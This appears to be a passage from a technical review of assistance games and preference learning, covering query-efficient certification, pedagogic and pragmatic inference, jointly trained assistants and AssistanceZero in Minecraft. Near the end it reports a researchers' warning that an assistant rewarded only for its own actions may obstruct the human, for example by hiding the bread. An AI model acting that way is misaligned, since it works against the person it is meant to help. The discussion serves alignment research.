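None of these trained models comes with a proof that it asks enough questions, or that fewer would not have been enough. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a more restricted problem. A learner starts with a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments, and looks for a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. It cannot experiment on patients, but it can consult a *collaborator*, which is a computer model of how a physician makes decisions, connected to a simulated patient.

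In each query, the learner chooses the patient's condition and the stage of treatment. The collaborator picks a treatment according to its own fixed policy, which may be poor. The simulator then returns a reward and the patient's next condition. Since the learner sees the rewards, it does not have to infer what the collaborator wants, and the guarantee is that it finds a good policy, not that it recovers a hidden reward function. But it still faces the same problem of choosing which queries to make when their number is limited.

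To confirm that a candidate policy is good enough, the learner has to compare it with every rival policy. Each comparison is reliable when, roughly,

Σ Γ / N ≤ b²

The sum runs over all combinations of state, stage and action. For each combination, N is the number of observations and Γ measures how much its randomness affects the comparison between the two policies. The margin b is ε plus the candidate's lead over the rival. With ε = 0.01, a rival that trails by 0.10 has a margin of 0.11, and one that trails by 0.02 has a margin of 0.03. If Γ is the same for both, the closer comparison needs (0.11 / 0.03)², or about 13, times as many observations. The learner should therefore concentrate its queries on close decisions, even if its records cover other situations less well. As in value-of-information analysis, a query is useful only if resolving the uncertainty could change the choice of policy.

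Zhang and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly discards policies that are clearly worse, then queries the comparisons that remain difficult. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops after a finite number of queries and returns a policy whose shortfall is below a known bound. The bound is at most ε if the available evidence allows it. The main term in the number of queries nearly matches an approximation of the minimum any method would need.

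Queries cannot always make the learner as accurate as required. If the physician model never prescribes a certain drug for a certain condition, no number of queries will show what the drug does there, and the learner has only its original records to rely on. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting limit on accuracy the *certification limit*. Their algorithm detects when more queries can no longer help enough, then stops with a weaker bound. The same problem arises when a principal never does something in front of the assistant, unless the assistant can ask her about it directly.

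In three simulated problems, a faster version of the algorithm needed 5 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread them evenly or aimed them at gaps in the records. In a test with data on how cancer cells respond to two drugs, it needed about 6,000 queries, roughly a third as many as those methods. The proofs do not cover the way the faster version reuses data. The version with proofs also outperformed the alternatives, but in the simulations it used 16 to 44 times as many queries as the faster one. The theory also assumes the states and actions are few enough to list, so it does not apply to open-ended conversation.

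### Questions in both directions

A principal can give better answers if she knows what the assistant currently believes. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* with a game in which 135 people each commanded three simulated robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map, and their four goals were saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The game assigned each goal a percentage for its importance, which only the commander could see.

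In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. With three proposals there are 2³ = 8 possible replies, so a round could yield at most 3 bits of information. The scouts then assigned more probability to the weights under which the commander's reply made sense. They also assumed that she chose replies partly to teach them.

Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the route was among the fastest available. The third saw the proposals, the brief reasons, and a full explanation of what the scout was giving up and how its estimate of the commander's priorities had changed. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the scouts ranked the goals.

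| What the commander saw | Scouts' ranking of her goals (τ) | Her estimate of what the scouts believed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game |
| Brief reasons | 0.4 | Improved |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | Improved most |

Without ties, a τ of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the explanations must have helped by leading people to give more informative feedback. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game.

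Commanders understood the scouts' beliefs more accurately after full explanations than after brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have been too busy with the map to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting routes gave them no way to express what they now understood. If the second reason is right, the scouts would have needed a richer kind of query to benefit, such as asking which goal they were overrating.

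The commanders could not ask the scouts questions of their own, such as what a scout would have done if time mattered less. Yuan and colleagues proposed adding such questions in future work to increase trust, which the explanations had not measurably changed. The priorities were also on the screen throughout the game, so the commanders never had to work out what they wanted.

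## Teaching through actions and interpreting them as teaching

The commanders in Yuan and colleagues' game could only accept or reject the scouts' proposals. In many tasks, the principal also acts herself, and she can choose her actions partly to teach. In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, for example, she began with tomatoes to show that she wanted soup.

Behaviour is *pedagogic* if the principal chooses it partly for what an observer will learn from it. A *pragmatic* observer allows for this possibility. A *literal* observer, as in standard IRL, interprets every action as if the principal were not teaching.

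### Paperclips and staples

The paperclips and staples example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a game in which a principal and a robot each move once. Each paperclip is worth θ to the principal and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The principal moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

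An expert who ignores the robot compares rewards of 2θ for two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) for two staples and 1 for one of each. One of each is never better than both alternatives, and ties with them only at θ = 0.5.

If a robot assumes it is watching such an expert and she makes two paperclips, it infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot should act as if θ were equal to this average, so it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

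A principal who knows how the robot will respond can add its output to her own.

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is better than making paperclips when 92θ < 51, that is, when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). By symmetry, it is better than making staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). The best teacher therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these values, whereas the expert does so only at the midpoint, θ = 0.5.

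At θ = 0.49, for example, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then adds 90 staples, worth 45.9. The teacher instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot adds 50 of each, worth 50. Compared with the expert, the teacher gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

A robot that knows she is teaching will respond the same way. When she makes one of each, it infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 0.5. The robot learns only which of three ranges contains θ, but knowing θ exactly would change its choice among three actions only in two intervals, each about 0.001 wide, at the edges of the middle range.

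The benefit of teaching is also limited to values of θ near the middle. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3. The game proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but a designer needs other evidence to judge how much teaching helps.

### Demonstrations designed to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. A simulated principal steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a particular point on the grid. The robot knew these points but not the weights, which it estimated with a standard IRL algorithm.

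The expert demonstrator maximised her own reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone with reward parameter θ. The expression is the reward she earns during the demonstration minus a penalty for giving the robot a false impression, and η sets the balance between the two.

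On a map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the maximum was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward function than expert demonstrations did, with both 3 and 10 features. Teaching helped even though the robot always assumed it was watching an expert.

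The IRL algorithm also has a setting for how reliably the robot expects the demonstrator to choose, which plays the role of β. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, while one that expects a perfect path cannot distinguish between sets of weights for which the same path is best. Between these extremes, different weights lead the robot to expect different feature totals, so it can tell them apart from a well-chosen path.

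These demonstrators were simulated, but real people also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016), 60 online participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points that a second person would win on a new grid after watching them.

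People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching went out of their way to step on different safe colours, and often walked back and forth between them. They made an average of 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for the others, without losing points overall. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward function more accurately from the teaching routes.

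In another experiment, participants walked to one of three goals. Reaching the goal revealed which one it was, but people asked to show a partner the goal still favoured routes that pointed to it clearly. For two of the goals, they took such a route in an average of 1.82 of three attempts, compared with 1.05 for people who were just collecting the reward.

### Expecting to be taught

If people teach through their actions, a robot that expects this may learn more from each action. But this makes the inference circular, because the principal's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions.

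In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a rule for how the principal acts and a matching rule for how the robot interprets her actions. The principal chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q now includes the benefit of changing the robot's belief. The robot uses these same probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The algorithm finds both rules by working backwards from the end of the task. The model assumes that the principal can work out what the robot believes, and treats her mistakes about this as part of the randomness in her choices.

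In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially thinks she wants salad. When at one point she does nothing, a literal robot still thinks she wants salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make this clear, so she must want soup. She acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the soup.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four recipes. They compared a pragmatic robot paired with a teaching principal to a literal robot paired with a principal who acted as if the robot already knew the recipe. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

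| How reliably the principal chooses | Neither allows for teaching | Pragmatic robot and teaching principal |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

In these simulations, each robot had a correct model of its principal. More than one pair of rules can also fit together, as with the two conventions in the sandwich-or-soup kitchen.

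The faster planning algorithm of Malik and colleagues can also calculate such solutions. Let σ be a plan for the robot. It specifies the robot's next action, aᴿ, and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ the principal might take. If s includes both the state of the world and θ, the value of the plan is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐᴴ Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum represents a principal who knows θ and picks her best action, taking the robot's follow-up into account, so the calculation already includes teaching. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the algorithm replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by their probabilities.

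With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

Some solutions contain surprising signals. In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. At the same time, the principal prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would make no sense if she were cooking alone. But the robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it concludes she wants a sandwich, and they can both prepare bread in the next round.

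Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the principal is teaching. The table shows how often simulated pairs made the right dish in a task with three ingredients and four recipes, when both robots assumed that the principal never made mistakes.

| Principal | Robot that expects teaching | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
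| Teaches, with some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Does not teach, without mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Does not teach, with some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Whether the principal taught mattered far more than whether the robot expected teaching. The literal robot did worse with teachers only if it also assumed the principal was error-prone, which lowered its success rate to 75%.

In a pilot study, 12 people cooked on screen with both kinds of robot. They succeeded more often with the pragmatic one when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten preferred the pragmatic robot, but the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, which may have influenced their ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both.

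### The ceiling on a literal observer

A literal robot may fail to understand even a person who chooses perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a building task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person moves first. They have already put one block on top of another, and each has one block left. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

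They analyse the task with four levels of reasoning:

- At level 0, a person pursues her goal as if she were alone.
- At level 1, a literal robot assumes that it is watching a level-0 person.
- At level 2, a pedagogic person expects a level-1 robot and considers how it will respond to each of her moves.
- At level 3, a pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a level-2 person.

Suppose she wants the low shape and puts her block at the side. At level 0, this is the only good move for the low shape, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the tall one. A literal robot will therefore still consider it possible that she wants the tall shape and happened to start at the side.

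Let θ* be her true goal and θ′ the alternative, and suppose that every good level-0 move for θ* is also good for θ′. If θ* has k good moves and θ′ has m, a perfectly reliable person makes any particular shared move with probability 1/k under θ* and 1/m under θ′. After seeing such a move, a literal robot gives θ* the probability

m · b(θ*) / (m · b(θ*) + k · b(θ′))

where b is its belief beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*, because it stays below 1 even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake.

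In the building task, m = 2 and k = 1. If the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 0.2, her move at the side can raise it only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3. The tall shape still seems more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. So they build the tall shape whichever move she makes. This happens whenever the initial probability of the low shape is below 1/3.

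### When one action is enough

A level-2 person compares her moves by predicting how a level-1 robot would respond, assuming that it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the robot chooses by the exponential rule with β = 1 and again starts by assigning the low shape a probability of 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, there is a 34% chance that the robot puts its block there too. If she puts hers on top, there is an 88% chance that the robot puts its block at the side. Her expected rewards are as follows.

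| Her goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The side is now her best move only if she wants the low shape, and the top only if she wants the tall one. A level-3 robot that assumes she chooses perfectly becomes certain of her goal after one move, from any initial belief that rules out neither shape.

The signal depends on the imagined level-1 robot making mistakes. If it never did, it would always respond to a block at the side by placing one on top, and the pair would build the tall shape after either move. Both moves would then be worth 0 to someone who wanted the low shape and 2 to someone who wanted the tall one, so neither person would have a reason to prefer one move over the other.

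The real person also has to choose reliably. If the level-3 robot assumes that she chooses with β = 1, seeing her put a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape only from 20% to 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5, the probability rises to 71%, and it builds the right one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this approach is optimal for the whole task under two conditions, in the limit where both agents choose perfectly:

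- No action is a best level-2 action for more than one goal.
- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, a robot that responds as well as possible can still achieve the same total reward as if it had known the goal from the start.

They call games that meet both conditions *action-separable*. The building task qualifies, because the pair earns the maximum of 2 for either shape. The office-supplies game does not, because the principal gives up some reward to signal her preference when θ = 0.49. A game with more goals than actions cannot qualify either. With ten dishes and four possible actions, at least two dishes must share a signal, and the robot would need to see more than one move to tell those dishes apart.

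Their algorithm checks both conditions before using the shortcut. The computation grows with the number of goals times the number of actions available to each agent, so it is fast enough to run during the interaction. They tested it by calculating the robot's belief in the building task for a range of priors and levels of reliability. The pragmatic belief approached certainty as the assumed reliability rose, while the literal belief stopped at the ceiling. No people took part, so the results do not show whether anyone would use these signals.

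### When the robot misjudges the teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argued that a literal robot, which doesn't interpret human actions as teaching, may be the safer choice. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is not teaching is equally likely to walk on either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

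Suppose the robot considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot now assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain that it is not. If the person was teaching, the literal robot is right to think grass is probably not allowed, but it should be more confident. If she was not teaching and happened to choose the pavement, the pragmatic robot may be certain that grass is not allowed when it is.

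Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both players receive the same reward, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. A pragmatic robot with a teacher
2. A literal robot with a teacher
3. A literal robot with someone who is not teaching
4. A pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching

Mistaking a teacher for someone who is not teaching is never worse than the reverse mistake, and the proof takes three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as a literal robot would. Second, the teacher adapts to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who is not teaching. Third, the literal robot is the best response to someone who is not teaching, so a pragmatic robot cannot do better with that person.

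They then tested both robots on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on coloured tiles. As predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

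Some participants may have forgotten or ignored the instruction to teach. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

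A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan proved that one model can predict actions better than another but infer goals worse. To infer a goal, the robot compares how likely an action is under each goal, and a model that fits most actions closely may still get this comparison wrong for the few ambiguous actions. In their proof, the data contain twice as many cases of one goal as of the other, but the robot considers the two equally likely. The less accurate model happens to compensate for this mismatch.

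Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their building task shows how both sides can be right. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape, the robot knows this, and everyone chooses without mistakes. The table shows how often each pair would build the right shape.

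| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Does not teach | 80% | 60% |
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always helps to build the tall shape, which is right for 80% of people. The pragmatic robot can build either. But a person who wants the tall shape and is not teaching puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly concludes that she wants the low one.

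In this example, the pragmatic robot succeeds more often on average than the literal robot if more than half of the people teach. If only 1% of people wanted the low shape, about 98% would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better. If more than a third wanted it, the two robots would behave identically, because the literal robot's belief would no longer stay below one half.

The choice therefore depends mainly on how likely the person is to use the signals that the robot expects. Wanting to teach is not enough, as the routes on coloured tiles show. The average success rate also does not show which people get the wrong shape. With the literal robot, people who want the low shape never get it, even if they know exactly how the robot works. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows the signals can get the shape she wants. The case for the pragmatic robot is stronger when the designer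 can explain the signals to users than when users have to guess them.

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could make robots easier to teach instead of building ever more elaborate assumptions about teaching into them. The results from the simulated kitchen support this, since a principal who taught did well with either kind of robot.

### Knowing what the robot has already learned

In the building task, the same signals work whatever the robot initially believes. But in longer tasks, a teacher needs to know what the robot has already learned, or she will waste time repeating it. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) studied teachers who show a robot pairs of examples and say which is better.

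On average, a comparison that the robot chooses for itself yields at most one bit of information. A teacher knows her own reward function, so she can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the reward functions the robot still considers possible, which gives the robot two bits. The robot learns much less from a pair if it has already ruled out most of the reward functions that the pair would eliminate.

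This can happen when several people teach the same robot. One member of a household teaches it where the cutlery goes, another teaches it where the mug goes, and then the first teaches it about the mug again. Mirenzi and Admoni let the robot correct such mistakes with an *understanding statement*, a pair of examples that shows something it already knows. The robot estimates what the teacher thinks it knows, then picks the true statement that corrects her error the most. A simpler version summarises the robot's average belief.

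In simulations with 10 to 30 features, the number of rounds the robot needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features.

| Who chose the pairs | Approximate rounds |
|---|---|
| The robot | 32 |
| Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned | 16 |
| Four alternating teachers, without statements | 22 |
| Four alternating teachers, with targeted statements | 19 |

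With 20 or more features, the simple summaries did not help. The simulated teachers knew the reward function exactly and chose their pairs by calculation.

The effects were smaller with real teachers. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons were hidden from view. The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward function with targeted statements than with simple summaries (by 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences) or no statements (by 0.30). Targeted statements also helped participants reduce the robot's regret more during their own turns than no statements did, but not significantly more than simple summaries, which do not require the robot to model the teacher.

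## Learning through joint trial and error

When a principal and an assistant work on a task together, the principal can see how the assistant uses what it has learned. If it reaches for a second slice of bread while she is making soup, she can take the slice away, and the assistant learns something it might never have thought to ask about. The assistant can also change her situation to see how she responds, or start on work that will be useful whatever she wants.

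Laidlaw and colleagues observed a correction of this kind in the video game Minecraft, where their assistant helps people build houses whose design it doesn't know. The assistant made the walls of one house too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others.

To generalise like this, the assistant has to treat the correction as evidence about θ as well as an instruction about one block. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to walls four blocks high and 40% to walls three blocks high, and has just laid the fourth row. If the player wants three rows, there is a 50% chance that she breaks one of these blocks in the next minute. If she wants four, the chance is 2%, because her hand might slip. If she does break one, the probability of three rows rises to

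(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 94%

If she leaves the row alone, the probability falls to 25%, because a player who wanted three rows would often have stepped in by then. This second inference is sound only if she was watching, because the missing correction is hardly evidence if she was busy on the far side of the house.

### One plan for learning and acting

Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), compared two designs for an assistant in a TalkRL podcast interview. A *reward-learning* system has two modules, one that works out what the person wants and one that acts on the answer. An *assistance* system has a single policy that does both, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

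In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and cannot be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. The robot can make the crust, wait until she comes home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that has to finish learning before it acts cannot follow this plan, because the robot makes the crust before it asks about the filling.

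Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling takes half an hour, and Alice will be home in two hours. The assistance robot has the pie ready 30 minutes after she arrives, while a robot that learns first has it ready 90 minutes after she arrives. A robot that guesses can finish before she arrives, but it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right filling.

Updating the estimate more often would not by itself fix the two-module design. A robot could revise its estimate after every step but still plan as if it will learn nothing more. It would make the crust, since every pie needs one, and then immediately choose a filling, because a robot that doesn't expect Alice's answer has no reason to wait for it.

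Shah and his co-authors also showed that reward learning is equivalent to a two-phase assistance problem in which the robot asks all its questions before it does anything else. If the robot can ask the same questions in both settings, the best assistance policy does at least as well as reward learning, because the robot can still ask them all at the start. Finding that policy is harder, since the robot has to plan its questions and its other actions together.

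The comparison concerns what a system does, which Shah distinguished from how designers train it. Designers can use ratings, demonstrations and other human feedback to train a system that behaves like either design.

### Training a principal and an assistant together

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, used practice to find such a policy. They trained two neural networks together, one as the principal and one as the assistant, on many small tasks. In each task, the pair had ten steps to collect all the objects of one class from a grid that held two. Training repeated the following steps:

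1. Place the objects and choose the target class.
2. Tell the principal the target, but not the assistant.
3. Let both agents move at the same time, each with a memory of what it has seen during the task.
4. After the task, adjust both networks to increase the reward they share, and clear their memories.

The assistant received no reward signal during a task, so it could discover the target only by observing the principal. It kept its inferences about the target in memory until the task ended. Over thousands of tasks, training adjusted the network's weights so that the assistant became better at making these inferences. After training, a person could take the principal's place.

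The table shows the average reward on 100 new tasks, using a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects. In one version, each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4.

| Who played | Moves are free | Principal's moves are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Pair in which both know the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Trained pair, assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

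When moves carried no penalty, the principal did most of the collecting and the assistant contributed 1.3 of the 4.6. When moves were penalized, the assistant contributed 3.2 of the 3.6. In some of those tasks it worked out the target from a single move by the principal, and in others from the principal staying still. Memory mattered because the assistant had to be able to act on a signal several steps later.

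Woodward and colleagues then limited each agent's view to the neighbouring squares and put the objects around the edge of the grid. The assistants learned to walk with the principal until they saw it make a move that revealed the target. They gathered this information because it helped them collect the right objects, although they were not rewarded for gathering it. The pair earned 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

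Principals and assistants developed a wordless form of question and answer on a small L-shaped grid with a single object, which each pair should either collect or leave. Each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.1. On half the tasks the researchers told the assistant which class to collect, but the principal could not tell whether they had, so always volunteering the information would have wasted moves half the time. An assistant that did not know the target asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal answered by moving until it could see the object, then taking one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The pairs trained and tested on the same eight possible tasks, so they may have learned a routine for those tasks instead of a general skill of asking.

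In the last experiment, the agents saw images of the grid, and the target was either lemons or plums. Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a statistically significant difference. Of the 4.2, they collected 2.9 themselves and the assistant contributed 1.3. The trained principal gained more from help, scoring 4.6 with an assistant and 3.9 alone. The assistant had to learn only one bit of information, which of the two fruits the person wanted.

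### Failed training and private conventions

Training two agents at once is unstable because each is learning to work with a partner that keeps changing. On the image version of the task, most runs of the original method collapsed to a joint reward below 0.1. Each network had to predict the whole shared reward, including the part due to its partner, without seeing the partner's actions.

Woodward and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the prediction during training:

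Q ≈ V(both observations) + A(principal's action) + A(assistant's action)

V is the value of the situation, which one shared network estimates from what both agents see. Each A is the *advantage* of an action, or how it compares with the best action available to that agent. Each agent then has to learn only its own advantages and can act without V once training ends. The split assumes that the two actions affect future reward independently, which is often false, since both agents may go for the same lemon. Splitting the value this way lowered the failure rate only from 75% to 64%.

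In the task with limited views, each successfully trained pair always set off in the same direction, but the direction varied from run to run. If all four directions were equally common, a principal and an assistant from different runs would choose the same one only a quarter of the time. The sandwich-or-soup kitchen has the same problem, since either convention works only if both partners follow it. Woodward and colleagues thought that such habits would also make the assistants less likely to work well with people. They proposed training each assistant with a population of principals so that it could not depend on one principal's habits.

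An assistant can also learn a partner's convention after they meet, if the partner keeps to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues base their algorithms for repeated assistance games on this division of labour. The principal uses a planning algorithm to choose a convention for both players and follows her half of it. The assistant does not know the plan and learns by trial and error which replies to her actions earn the most. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan changes no more than S times in T rounds, and the pair's regret is then at most

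planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret with S changes + δT

The planner's regret and the total regret are both measured against the same fraction of the best reward in hindsight. *Tracking regret* compares the assistant with a partner that always switches to the best reply when the plan changes.

Suppose that, in a kitchen, the principal always starts with bread when she wants a sandwich and meat when she wants soup. After enough dinners, an assistant that tries different responses will learn the right one to each. If she changed these signals every few dinners, the assistant would never catch up. The principal should therefore be stable and the assistant adaptive, and many standard learning algorithms would work for the assistant. The result assumes that her preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, and it has not been tested with people, who would have to follow the planning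 algorithm themselves.

### Assistance with more goals than anyone could list

The Minecraft assistance game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with such games had fewer than 20. A principal and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the principal sees the design. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. Some help, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

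The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known design, but not to help with an unknown one. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human, on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | House built by the assistant |
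|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the design and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The signal is noisy because the shared reward also depends on what the human does, and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most guesses are wrong. Placing a block with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), while doing nothing scores zero, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

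The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made the signal clearer. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from working so that it can do the work itself. In the kitchen, for example, it might hide the bread from the human.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. These simulations require knowing what each move leads to and how good the result is. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the value of the situation, the human's likely next action, and the likely design.

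For each of the 1,100 locations, the network gives a probability to each of the ten block types, so it outputs 11,000 numbers instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, because each location is scored separately. If the network gives stone a 70% probability at an empty location, the estimated reward for placing stone there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

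Before each action during training, the program runs many simulations through a branching tree of possible futures, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Choose an action for the assistant.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted designs.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, and estimate its value with the network.
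5. Use the result to update the estimated value of every action along the path.

In the first step, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history of the game, Q is the average result of action a in earlier simulations, and π is how strongly the network recommends a. N(h) is the number of earlier choices at this point, N(h, a) is how many of them were a, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and N(h) = 16. Placing stone has Q = 0.4 and π = 0.6 after 12 tries, for a score of 0.58. Digging has Q = 0.3 and π = 0.3 after three tries, for a score of 0.60. The program tries digging next, although placing stone has had better average results so far.

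After a batch of games, the training program compares each of the network's outputs with what happened. It knows the true house and uses it to train the design output, so that output improves even when the assistant has built nothing. The assistant was no help without a memory of earlier moves. The search mattered only for training, since the finished network did just as well when it chose actions without it.

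### Which simulated human to train with

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build houses as efficiently as possible. Three learned to imitate recordings of 18 games played by five people, who had help from an experienced player in half of the games. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to find actions that are both human-like and effective.

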